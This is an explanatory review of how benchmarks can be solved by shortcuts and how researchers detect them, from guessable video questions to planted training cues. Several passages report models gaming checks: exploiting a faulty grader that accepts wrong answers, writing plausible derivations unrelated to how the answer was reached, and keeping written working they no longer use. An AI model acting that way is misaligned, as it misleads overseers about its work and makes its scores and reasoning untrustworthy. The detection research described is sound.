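Asking an untrained model to answer blind shows what it can already do. It doesn't show what a model could learn from the habits of the people or programs that wrote the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a check for this, the Test-set Stress-Test, which designers can run before they release a benchmark:

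1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any images or video.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, also without images or video.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth part once.

Each question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gave to the right option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer was to the right one. A high score marks a question as guessable, and the average over all questions measures how guessable the benchmark is. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

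Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B and compared its scores before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (room layouts in video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
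| MMMU (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Chance is about 42 on CV-Bench and 25 on MMStar and VideoMME.

The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates, which leaves patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 cases where they are an option, while a bookcase is never right in 42. Object sizes are predictable too. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench are about 90 cm along their longest side and hardly vary, so a solver that knows the usual size of a dishwasher can answer without the video.

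An ordinary blind test would have missed some of this. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to chance on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, and its two scores were about the same. Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from MMMU's questions, but GPT-4o answered 52% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to what it already knew. Their test does not separate knowledge of the subject from memory of the questions.

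The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a pattern matters even if no current model exploits it, because once people treat a benchmark as a measure of progress, they and their training methods will find the easiest way to raise the score. Brown and colleagues saw this happen on a small scale. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that processes video, on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but were about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the video and by 18.8 points when it was tested without it. Someone who saw only the first figure could have mistaken it for a large improvement in spatial understanding.

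### Removing the guessable questions

Once each question has a guessability score, a designer can remove the most guessable ones. Brown and colleagues' automatic procedure removes a batch, reruns the stress test on the rest, and repeats. The repetition is necessary because removing questions changes the patterns among those that remain. If half the answers are "2" and the designer deletes most of those questions, "3" may become the best guess.

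However, they used handwritten filters for each type of question to make the version of VSI-Bench they released. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. If the filters removed the right questions, a model's score without video should fall further than its score with video, widening the gap between the two.

| Model | Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | All | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
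| LLaVA-Video-7B | After filtering | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on similar questions | All | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on similar questions | After filtering | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Cambrian-S | All | 66.1 | 46.9 | 19.2 |
| Cambrian-S | After filtering | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at about 12.4 for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B and 19.4 for Cambrian-S, so the effect depended on which questions were removed. The automatic procedure also beat random removal when it treated each question type separately, with gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B. On MMMU, where the stress test had shown little to learn, automatic removal did no better than random removal.

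The filtering helped most with the two models that scored highest without video, but it did not remove every shortcut. After filtering, the trained LLaVA-Video-7B still scores 32.0 without video, compared with 20.3 for the untrained version. The filtering also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. There is also no single correct list of questions to remove. Brown and colleagues ran a second, simpler diagnostic program, and of the 1,132 questions that at least one of the two programs would have removed, both would have removed only 68.

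Asadi and colleagues use a blunter rule, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. Much of that could be luck, because if three models guess independently on questions with five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time.

The rule also distorts the scores on the questions that remain, because all three models got every one of those questions wrong without the image. A model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. On MicroVQA, the three models scored 62–69% with images before the rule was applied and 15–23% on the remaining questions, where chance is 20%. Asadi and colleagues therefore say that the new scores are only good for comparing the three models with each other. shash42 warns of a related effect in benchmarks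 that keep only the questions a model got wrong, where a new model of the same ability that makes different mistakes would appear to be a great improvement.

### NoSense

*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) presents NoSense, a program written for VSI-Super-Recall, in which Yang and colleagues ask a model where odd objects appeared in a long video. Unlike the substitute solvers described so far, which exploit the text of a question, NoSense uses the video, but hardly any of it.

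To make a test item, Yang and colleagues take a video tour of a home and edit an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, into four frames. The bear might appear on a bed, then in a bathtub, in a sink and on the floor. They join this video to other tours to make one that lasts between 10 minutes and 4 hours. The model must choose which of four orders matches the object's appearances, so random guessing would score 25% on average. They intended the task to test "spatial supersensing", which for them includes remembering a continuous experience and building an internal model of the space.

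NoSense relies on SigLIP 2, an existing model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, in such a way that a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. It works as follows:

1. Take one frame per second and convert each frame separately.
2. Compare each frame with the phrase "teddy bear", and keep only the four best matches, in the order in which they appeared.
3. Compare each of the four frames with each combination of bear and place, such as "teddy bear" and "bathtub".
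4. For each order on offer, add up how well the first frame matches the first place, the second frame the second place, and so on. Choose the order with the highest total.

At one frame per second, a four-hour video has 14,400 frames, and NoSense keeps only four of them. It has no language model or map of the rooms, and it doesn't track objects. The only information it uses about time is the order of the four frames.

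| Length of video | NoSense | Cambrian-S with its memory system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| 30 minutes | 98.3% | 41.7% |
| 60 minutes | 96.7% | 40.0% |

NoSense still scored about 95% on videos of two and four hours. Even when Udandarao and colleagues gave it the raw question instead of the object's name, it scored 90% on the 10-minute videos and 75% on the 60-minute ones.

Yang and colleagues had looked for shortcuts in other video benchmarks by giving a model either a single frame or captions of 32 frames. Neither check could have exposed this shortcut, because a single frame cannot show the order of four events, and 32 frames from a long video will usually miss most of the edited frames.

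### The Cambrian-S team's reply

Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to Yang and colleagues before publication and printed the reply. Yang and colleagues called the experiments sound and accepted a separate criticism, that Cambrian-S's counting method fails when a video returns to the same rooms. But they disagreed, for two reasons, that NoSense shows the recall task to be unsuitable.

Yang and colleagues defend their task partly by comparing it to needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a language model has to find a sentence hidden in a long document. Anyone can find the sentence with a search tool, but the tests are still useful for measuring how well a language model handles long texts. They say their task is likewise meant for general models with long memories, whereas NoSense is a single-purpose tool.

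This is a fair defence of the task as a test of memory. If everyone agrees that the model must work without a search tool, its score is some evidence of how well it remembers. Yang and colleagues originally claimed more, however. They presented the task as "exposing the need for true spatial reasoning", but a general model could pass without any, by remembering four frames and nothing about how the rooms fit together. Cambrian-S's own memory system works in a similar way, since it retrieves the stored frames that best match the question.

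The other reason is that NoSense must be given the question about the teddy bear from the start, because it uses the question to choose which frames to keep. Yang and colleagues say they assumed that a model would not be given the question until after the video, much as people notice things before anyone asks about them. They admit in their reply that their paper did not explain this clearly, but the paper does describe Cambrian-S's memory as working without access to later questions. Udandarao and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that NoSense works under the same constraints as Cambrian-S.

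Hiding the question would defeat NoSense as written, but the program could easily be changed to store the numbers for every frame and search them when the question arrived. It would then find the same four frames and give the same answers. With a thousand numbers per frame at two bytes each, a four-hour video would take up about 29 megabytes. To prevent this, the rules would have to both hide the question and limit how much a solver can store. Such limits would be reasonable, since Cambrian-S has a memory of fixed size, but the test would still measure how well a solver decides what to remember.

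### The test and the model

NoSense's 98% does not show how Cambrian-S got its 45%. Udandarao and colleagues think it plausible that Cambrian-S also relied on finding a few matching frames, because the two systems have similar parts, but this is weak evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on the hour-long videos in Yang and colleagues' tests. It would have scored far higher if it had carried out NoSense's procedure competently, so it was not using this shortcut well.

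In natural language inference, an older kind of test, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. Programs given only the second sentence have beaten chance on several of these benchmarks, but that doesn't show that models trained on both sentences ignore the first. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a one-sentence program got right and rewrote the first sentence so that a different answer became correct. A model trained on both sentences was able to change its response to match, even though the second sentence still pointed to the old answer.

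That result came from one model, RoBERTa, and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models given the full input do sometimes rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

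## Experiments that plant a shortcut or take it away

Researchers can test whether a particular model depends on a shortcut by changing the shortcut and keeping everything else the same, as Srikanth and Rudinger did. A model that uses the target skill should score about the same after the change, while one that relies on the shortcut should score lower without it.

A researcher can plant a shortcut in the training data and see what the model learns, or remove a shortcut from the test items. Planting gives more control because the researcher knows exactly which examples contain the shortcut, but the cost of training usually limits this method to small models. Removing a shortcut produces an altered test, which can be used on an already trained model of any size.

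### A cue planted in film reviews

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained models to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Singh put some negative training sentences in capitals and some positive ones in lower case, and varied the share of training examples with this cue from 0 to 99%. Singh then tested each model twice, once on sentences that all had the cue and once on unaltered sentences.

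Llama 3.2 1B labelled 93.2% of the unaltered sentences correctly when it was trained without the cue. When 99% of the training examples contained the cue, it got 49.0%, no better than guessing. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The unaltered test was the same throughout. Every training sentence still contained the words that show whether the reviewer liked the film, but the cue gave the models an easier way to predict the label.

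Llama still scored 14.4 points lower on unaltered sentences than on cued ones when only 90% of the training examples had the cue. The kind of cue also matters. Singh tried starting positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:", which is as reliable a clue as capitals. After training with that cue in 99% of examples, Gemma still got 84.2% of unaltered sentences right.

The exact figures come from single training runs and depend on the amount of data. In a separate comparison with a larger training set, Llama got 69.6% of unaltered sentences right when 99% of the examples had capitals.

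### Arithmetic problems that give the answer away

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied whether a shortcut changes how a model uses its own written working. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 38 counts. Each training example is a problem, one line of working and an answer:

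(30 − 7) × 5 → 23 × 5 → 1

The answer is 1 because 23 × 5 is 115, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 38.

Some values of the last number in the problem make it possible to find the answer without fully working out the bracket. If the last number is 0, the answer is always 0. If it is 19, the answer is 0 when the bracket is even and 19 when it is odd. Wang and colleagues also count 2 as a shortcut value because it often makes the answer 0, but that happens only when the bracket comes to 0 or 19.

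Wang and colleagues tested whether a model used its working by replacing the first number in that line (the 23 above) with a random one and checking whether the final answer changed. The answer should usually change if the model follows the working rather than going straight from the problem to the answer. Throughout training, the answer stayed the same more often on problems with a shortcut value than on problems in general. They conclude that shortcuts make models more likely to skip the working.

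But the measure itself produces part of this difference. If 23 × 0 becomes 8 × 0, the correct answer is still 0, so even a model that follows its working will not change its answer. Such a model would keep its answer after every replacement when the last number is 0, after half of them when it is 19, and after about 5% when it is 2. Its average would be 52% on the shortcut problems and 8% on problems in general. Only a rate well above 52% on the shortcut problems would be evidence of skipping.

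The paper's main experiment avoids this difficulty. Its problems have the form a × b − c, with remainders after division by 97, so any change to the first number in the working changes the correct answer. Wang and colleagues put a random number into the working in 10% of the training examples, but altered the problem in only 1%. Following the working therefore gives the right answer about 90% of the time, while going straight from the problem gives it about 99% of the time. The model first learned to follow the working and reached about 90% accuracy. Later in training it stopped relying on the working, though it still wrote it out, and reached about 99%. When the training data contained no errors, the final model did use its working.

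### Training on theory-of-mind stories

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. An example of a first-order question is "Where does Anna think the ball is?" A second-order question would be "Where does Anna think Ben thinks it is?", and each higher order adds another such layer.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might produce the right answers, then tested them. They also looked for telltale wording. Four of the datasets had shortcuts. In Hi-ToM, which goes up to fourth-order questions, one rule was to say where the object was when the first person mentioned in the question left the scene. This rule gave the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

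They then trained two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM, another of the four, and tested them on both datasets. The training methods included imitating correct answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering correctly after writing out its reasoning.

| Model | Training on ExploreToM | Score on ExploreToM | Score on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | None | 49.5% | 38.5% |
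| 3 billion parameters | Imitation | 96.4% | 32.5% |
| 3 billion parameters | Reinforcement | 93.2% | 31.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Imitation | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Reinforcement | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Someone who saw only the ExploreToM scores would think the models had nearly mastered the skill, yet all of them got worse on Hi-ToM.

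After training directly on Hi-ToM, the model scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but 89.5% on first- and second-order ones. A solver that worked through the nested beliefs should find the longer chains harder. In one reply, the model worked out where Jack would think some beans were, then gave that as its answer to where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks they are.

Training on OpenToM, a dataset in which the check found no shortcuts, produced better results. With reinforcement learning, the larger model's score on OpenToM rose from 46% to 89%. When it was trained only on first-order questions, its score on second-order questions still rose from 46% to 74%. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM also raised its scores on two other datasets, from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. But imitation training on the same stories lowered the ToMATO score to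 56.8%, so using a dataset without known shortcuts was not enough to ensure improvement on other datasets.

The comparison is limited because OpenToM is a different dataset, not a version of ExploreToM with the shortcut removed. Models may learn more from it for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Hi-ToM is also an imperfect test because it has its own shortcut. The models whose scores fell on it may have become worse at reasoning or worse at finding that shortcut. A stricter experiment would train the same model on two versions of the same stories, one with the shortcut and one without.

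It is also unclear how far these training results apply to frontier models. The largest model in these experiments has 7 billion parameters, and each model was trained on a single narrow task. A frontier model learns from far more varied data, in which a cue such as capital letters predicts very little. But size alone does not prevent shortcuts. When Wang and colleagues enlarged their model from three layers to five, it began to skip its working sooner.

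### Counting the same chairs again

Researchers can test a finished system by removing a shortcut from the test items. Udandarao and colleagues did this with Cambrian-S, the video model that their program NoSense outscored on the recall task. They used the counting task, which asks how many objects of one kind, such as chairs, appear in a series of room tours. They made a new test, VSC-Repeat, by adding a copy of each of the task's 10-minute videos to its end. The second tour of the same rooms adds no new objects, so the right answer stays the same.

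| Video | Length | Cambrian-S's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 minutes | 42.0% |
| With two repeats added | 30 minutes | 3.6% |
| With five repeats added | 60 minutes | 0% |

Cambrian-S's counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of times the video played.

The cause is the counting method that Yang and colleagues designed. As the video plays, Cambrian-S predicts the next frame. When a prediction is badly wrong, the method treats this as a change of scene. It records a count for the scene that has just ended, clears the stored frames and starts again from zero. At the end it adds up all the counts, so a video with 10 chairs that plays three times gives a total of about 30.

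In the original benchmark no room appears twice, so adding up the scenes gives the right total. Nearly all of Cambrian-S's score depends on this method. When Yang and colleagues ran the model on the 10-minute videos at one frame per second without the resets, it scored 0.6%.

Longer videos might be harder for other reasons, so Udandarao and colleagues also looked at the original benchmark's longer videos, which keep showing new rooms. Cambrian-S's score did not collapse on those. For a version of the test in which the question is repeated at ten points during each video, Yang and colleagues report scores of 38% on 10-minute videos and about 28% on two-hour ones.

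The fall to 0% partly reflects the scoring rule, which gives no credit for a count that is wrong by half or more. A model that counted perfectly and then tripled its answer would score zero. The growing counts are better evidence because they show how the method responded to each repeat. A steady count would not have proved that a model could count, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave small numbers no matter how many objects the original videos contained, and a model like that might give the same wrong answer to every version of a video.

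Yang and colleagues accepted this criticism. They replied that they had deliberately left repeated scenes out of the benchmark because including them would be more realistic but would make a strong and general solution much harder to find. The next version, they added, probably needs them. Leaving them out was reasonable for a first attempt, but it makes the original 42% evidence only of counting in places the camera never revisits.

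Later benchmarks use more demanding videos. Gu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild*, collected unedited recordings averaging 39 minutes. GPT-5.4 scored 33% on the counting questions. *PlaceTally* (2026) introduces RevisitCount, in which about a third of room visits are returns. Cambrian-S scored 34.1 on it, but the model processed each video as a whole, so the result does not test the method of resetting and adding.

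### Taking away a hint

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use removal to define a shortcut in written reasoning. They gave models with 3 to 4 billion parameters mathematics and coding problems, along with one of three aids. In the mathematics problems these were:

- an open hint, which tells the model that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is such and such, and gives the right answer,
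- a hidden hint, in which the question's number is the answer, a pattern the model learns to use during reinforcement learning,
- a faulty checker during training, which accepts any answer divisible by 5 as well as the right one.

Reasoning counts as a shortcut if its answer passes with the aid and fails without it. Zhang and colleagues tested the hints by giving the model the same problem again without the hint, and the faulty checker by marking the same answer again with a sound checker. Exploiting the faulty checker is grader gaming, since it accepts incorrect answers, while using the hints is close to contamination. In all three cases, the model may write a plausible derivation that had little to do with its answer.

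Luck can distort these labels. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a certain problem 30% of the time. It will succeed with the hint and fail without it in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of paired attempts, and if the label is based on a single pair, each of those would be labeled a shortcut. Several attempts without the hint would make the label more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a sign of shortcuts that doesn't require knowing what the aid was. After each step of the reasoning, they interrupt the model and make it answer at once. They look at the probabilities p that it gives to each possible first token of the answer, and calculate

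commitment = Σ p log p

This is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one token, and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. Commitment builds up gradually over the steps of ordinary reasoning, but in shortcut reasoning it tends to be high near the start, before the written steps could have justified an answer.

The table shows how well this signal separates the two kinds of reasoning. Each figure is the chance that a random shortcut example scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover three models.

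| Aid | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Open hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Hidden hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Faulty checker | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

GPT-4o, which looked for shortcuts by reading the written reasoning, did worse for every model in all six settings. The signal is weaker for code, probably because the answers are longer and the first token reveals less about them.

Early commitment is not always a sign of a shortcut. A model that has learned that 7 × 8 is 56 will commit to that answer immediately. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult problems for the mathematics tests, which makes such cases rarer, but on an easy benchmark many legitimate answers would look like shortcuts.

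### Ten test inputs for each rule

A solver of ARC-style puzzles may find a rule that gives the right grid for only some inputs. Such a rule can easily pass when a puzzle has only one or two test inputs. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test inputs. The puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "count".

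The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced the right grid for 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one input in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. In most of the other puzzles, it may have found a rule that only partly worked.

Unrelated slips would also produce a drop, because one misplaced cell makes a grid wrong. If every grid had the same independent 63.5% chance of being right, the model would solve all ten in about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). It did much better than that, so its successes are concentrated in certain puzzles. It may have found the right rule for only some puzzles, or some rules may be harder to carry out without a slip.

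The three figures do little to distinguish wrong rules from slips, because slips alone could produce them. Suppose errors are independent within each puzzle, but the chance of success varies between puzzles according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.95 and 0.55. The solver then gets 63% of grids right, solves at least one input in 94% of puzzles and solves all ten in 23%. These results almost exactly match what Mondorf and colleagues observed, though the model assumes no wrong rules.

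Repeating the same input would help to distinguish a wrong rule from slips, since a wrong rule should give the same wrong grid each time, while slips should vary. Asking the model to state its rule, as Beger and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence.

Some of the failures could also come from puzzles whose examples don't determine the rule. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every puzzle by hand to prevent this. As a further check, they found that at least one of their models had solved each of the ten inputs in 68.9% of the puzzles, far more than the 23.2% that Qwen3.5-27B solved completely. This check doesn't establish whether the examples determine the rule in the other 31.1%.

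A much smaller model, VARC, was also trained on the puzzles' own examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right and solved all ten inputs in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, the figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. Extra examples rule out more of the wrong rules, so the improvement fits the idea that VARC had learned partial rules from the smaller set. But VARC also had eight times as many examples to train on, which could explain the improvement too.

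### When the altered test is harder for another reason

The main objection to all these tests is that an alteration can make an item harder without removing any shortcut. The language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. The original has been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on it. But the new counting puzzles also require answers in an unusual format, coloured bars drawn over the input grid, which may be harder to produce.

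Altering a test item can also damage it. Zhong and colleagues made small changes to stories, such as "like" to "dislike", that were meant to reverse the right answer. On OpenToM, the score of their model trained with reinforcement learning fell from 89% to 81%. When they read the errors, they found that most came from changes that had left the right answer unclear. Even harmless rewording can change a score. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, found that results on three social-reasoning benchmarks were highly sensitive to small differences in phrasing.

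One control is to make a change that is just as disruptive but leaves the shortcut in place. Pfungst did this when he left the blinders on Hans and let the questioner step into view. The longer videos with new rooms are the same kind of control for VSC-Repeat, since they add length without breaking the assumption that rooms never recur.

Researchers can also give the altered test to a model that had no chance to learn the shortcut. In Singh's film-review experiment, the model trained without capitals got 93.2% on the unaltered sentences, so they were not difficult. But the comparison model needs neutral training. Another of Singh's experiments used pairs of sentences in which shared words can suggest that the second follows from the first. The comparison model's training set had no examples in which this cue gave the right label, so it may have taught the opposite cue. *Counterfactual Test-Time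 Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has a cleaner comparison. In one of its tasks, 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men, compared with 5% of the paralegals. The comparison models train on data in which men are equally common in both occupations, so gender does not predict occupation.

*RepProbe* (2026) tests counting in video by changing how many times an action repeats while keeping the source video and the action the same. Earlier tests compared counts across different videos, which also differed in speed, length and content. Clips with more repetitions still tend to be longer, but the other differences largely disappear.

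Testing people on the same input a model receives can show whether an item is solvable from that input. In *CountVideoBench* (2026), twenty people counted objects in 104 videos, using the same ten frames per video that the models saw. They gave the exact number 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models. So the frames contained enough information to answer most of the questions, although the people could look at them for as long as they liked.

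## Reading the solutions: how right answers were reached

Unlike altering a test, reading a system's written reasoning can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, and it doesn't require changing the benchmark items.

Ren and colleagues took this approach with eleven language models' 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competition-level collections and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by specialists. The prompt asked the models to reason step by step and did not mention shortcuts.

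### Five kinds of shortcut

Most of the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found were of five kinds:

- numerical search, which closes in on a number by repeated calculation where the problem calls for a derivation,
- enumeration, which goes through candidates and often stops at the first that fits,
- pattern guessing, which extends a pattern from a few cases without proving that it continues,
- formula guessing, which puts forward a formula from memory or because it looks plausible,
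- answer guessing, which proposes an answer and checks only that it is consistent with the conditions.

One problem asked for a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. The model treated the terms as multiples of some number, rounded down. It estimated that number as 1.6 from the tenth term and settled on the golden ratio, about 1.618, because it fitted. A physics problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length. The model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the curve is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. It got full credit for the right answer, though the problem was meant to test the derivation.

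The table shows how often each kind appeared among 682 solutions that Ren and colleagues' automatic judges identified as shortcuts.

| Kind of shortcut | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Enumeration | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Pattern guessing | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Formula guessing | 44% | 66% | 19% |
| Answer guessing | 25% | 12% | 60% |
| Other, such as dropping a condition | 7% | 19% | 15% |

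The first three kinds of shortcut need a target that is easy to check, and such targets are more common in mathematics. The percentages are rough, because an early version of the judge matched a human expert's choice of kind in only 48% of the cases that both classified as shortcuts.

### Six consecutive primes

Ren and colleagues' main example of numerical search is an item that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model solved it in three steps:

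1. Six primes that are close together must all be near the sixth root of their product, which is about 200,162.3.
2. Test the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 to see which are prime.
3. Multiply runs of six consecutive primes until one gives the 32-digit number.

The search is small because the range contains 35 odd numbers, of which seven are prime, so there are only two runs of six to try. The primes are 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177 and 200,183.

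Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the search replaces the number-theoretic derivation they think the problem tests. That label is debatable, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is right and unique. Their criteria allow a solver to test candidates if the check is conclusive and specialists accept the method. The check is conclusive here, and Ren and colleagues do not describe the derivation they expected.

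A proof by search can still be a shortcut. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, gives a clearer example in its 2025 report *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. The example comes from the AIME, a school maths competition that contestants take by hand. One problem asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can get the exact answer by checking all 387 million triples, without any of the number theory that a contestant would use. Epoch AI therefore recommends disregarding AIME scores from models that could run code.

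An unusual method is not necessarily a shortcut, however. In another competition problem, the solver must find the probability that a line through two random points inside a regular hexagon crosses a pair of opposite sides. The reference solution builds up from triangles and rectangles. Grok 4 instead used coordinates and a quadruple integral. Epoch AI considered this reasonable and, in some ways, more dependable than the elegant reference solution.

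### How reliable are the judges?

Reading thousands of solutions by hand would take too long, so Ren and colleagues used experts to calibrate an automatic judge. Specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions as shortcuts or clean, without knowing what an earlier automatic judge had decided. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, formed the final judge and decided by majority vote. They saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. No model judged its own work, so a solution written by one of the three counted as a shortcut only if the other two both called it one.

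| Expert's label | Panel flagged it as a shortcut | Panel passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (103 solutions) | 63 | 40 |
| Clean (190 solutions) | 32 | 158 |

These counts leave out seven of the 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts on 221 of the remaining 293, or 75.4%, and found 61% of the shortcuts. A judge that passed every solution would have agreed with the experts 65% of the time.

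If the panel makes errors at the same rates as in the table, it underestimates the share of shortcuts only when the true share is above about 30%. For a true share p, it flags 0.61p + 0.17(1 − p) of the solutions, so it would report 21% if the true share were 10%. Ren and colleagues point out that the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely flagged, but their conclusion that all their rates are lower bounds is too general.

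The error rates probably differ between sets of problems. On easy problems the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, so it cannot have raised false alarms on 17% of the clean ones. The 300 solutions also included unusually many that the earlier judge had flagged. When Ren and colleagues corrected that judge's results for this selection, their estimates for the three strongest models rose from about 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The figures for hard problems as a whole are therefore probably too low, but a low figure for one model could still be too high.

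The automatic judge missed some errors that experts caught by redoing work it had accepted without checking. One solution included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, but the expert found that the number was 23² × 1867. Only one expert labelled each solution, so the labels can't be used to measure how often two experts would have agreed.

Software that checks for false steps is a poor substitute for reading the solutions. When Ren and colleagues ran such a checker on solutions with correct answers, it reported errors in 53% of the clean solutions and missed 15% of the shortcuts.

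### How many right answers are affected

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on HLE. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, which by definition are not shortcut solutions. Only strong models attempted the easy problems, so the comparison is also uneven. With only the strongest version from each model family included, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, a smaller but still large rise.

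Factors other than difficulty also affect how many solutions are flagged. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, one of the hardest collections, but 42% on HLE's mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that PHYBench's answers, which are often formulas, are harder to find by search than whole numbers.

To see how shortcuts affect a benchmark score, Ren and colleagues use *derivation-adjusted accuracy*, which counts an answer only if it is right and the panel did not flag the solution. The measure is the average of C(1 − H) over all items, where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the solution was flagged and 0 otherwise.

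GPT-5.5, for example, answered 48.1% of the items correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those correct answers. Its adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of right answers flagged | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
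| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first to third of the eleven models and Gemini 3.1 Pro from fifth to second. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from the voting rule. Gemini is one of the three judges, so both of the others had to flag its solutions, whereas any two of the three could flag a solution from GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3.

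Ren and colleagues say that the flagged share grows as models get weaker, which is true of the two weakest, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (28.8%), but there is no clear trend among the other nine. Shortcuts succeed more often for a strong model. About 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions had the right answer, compared with 7% of GPT-4.1's.

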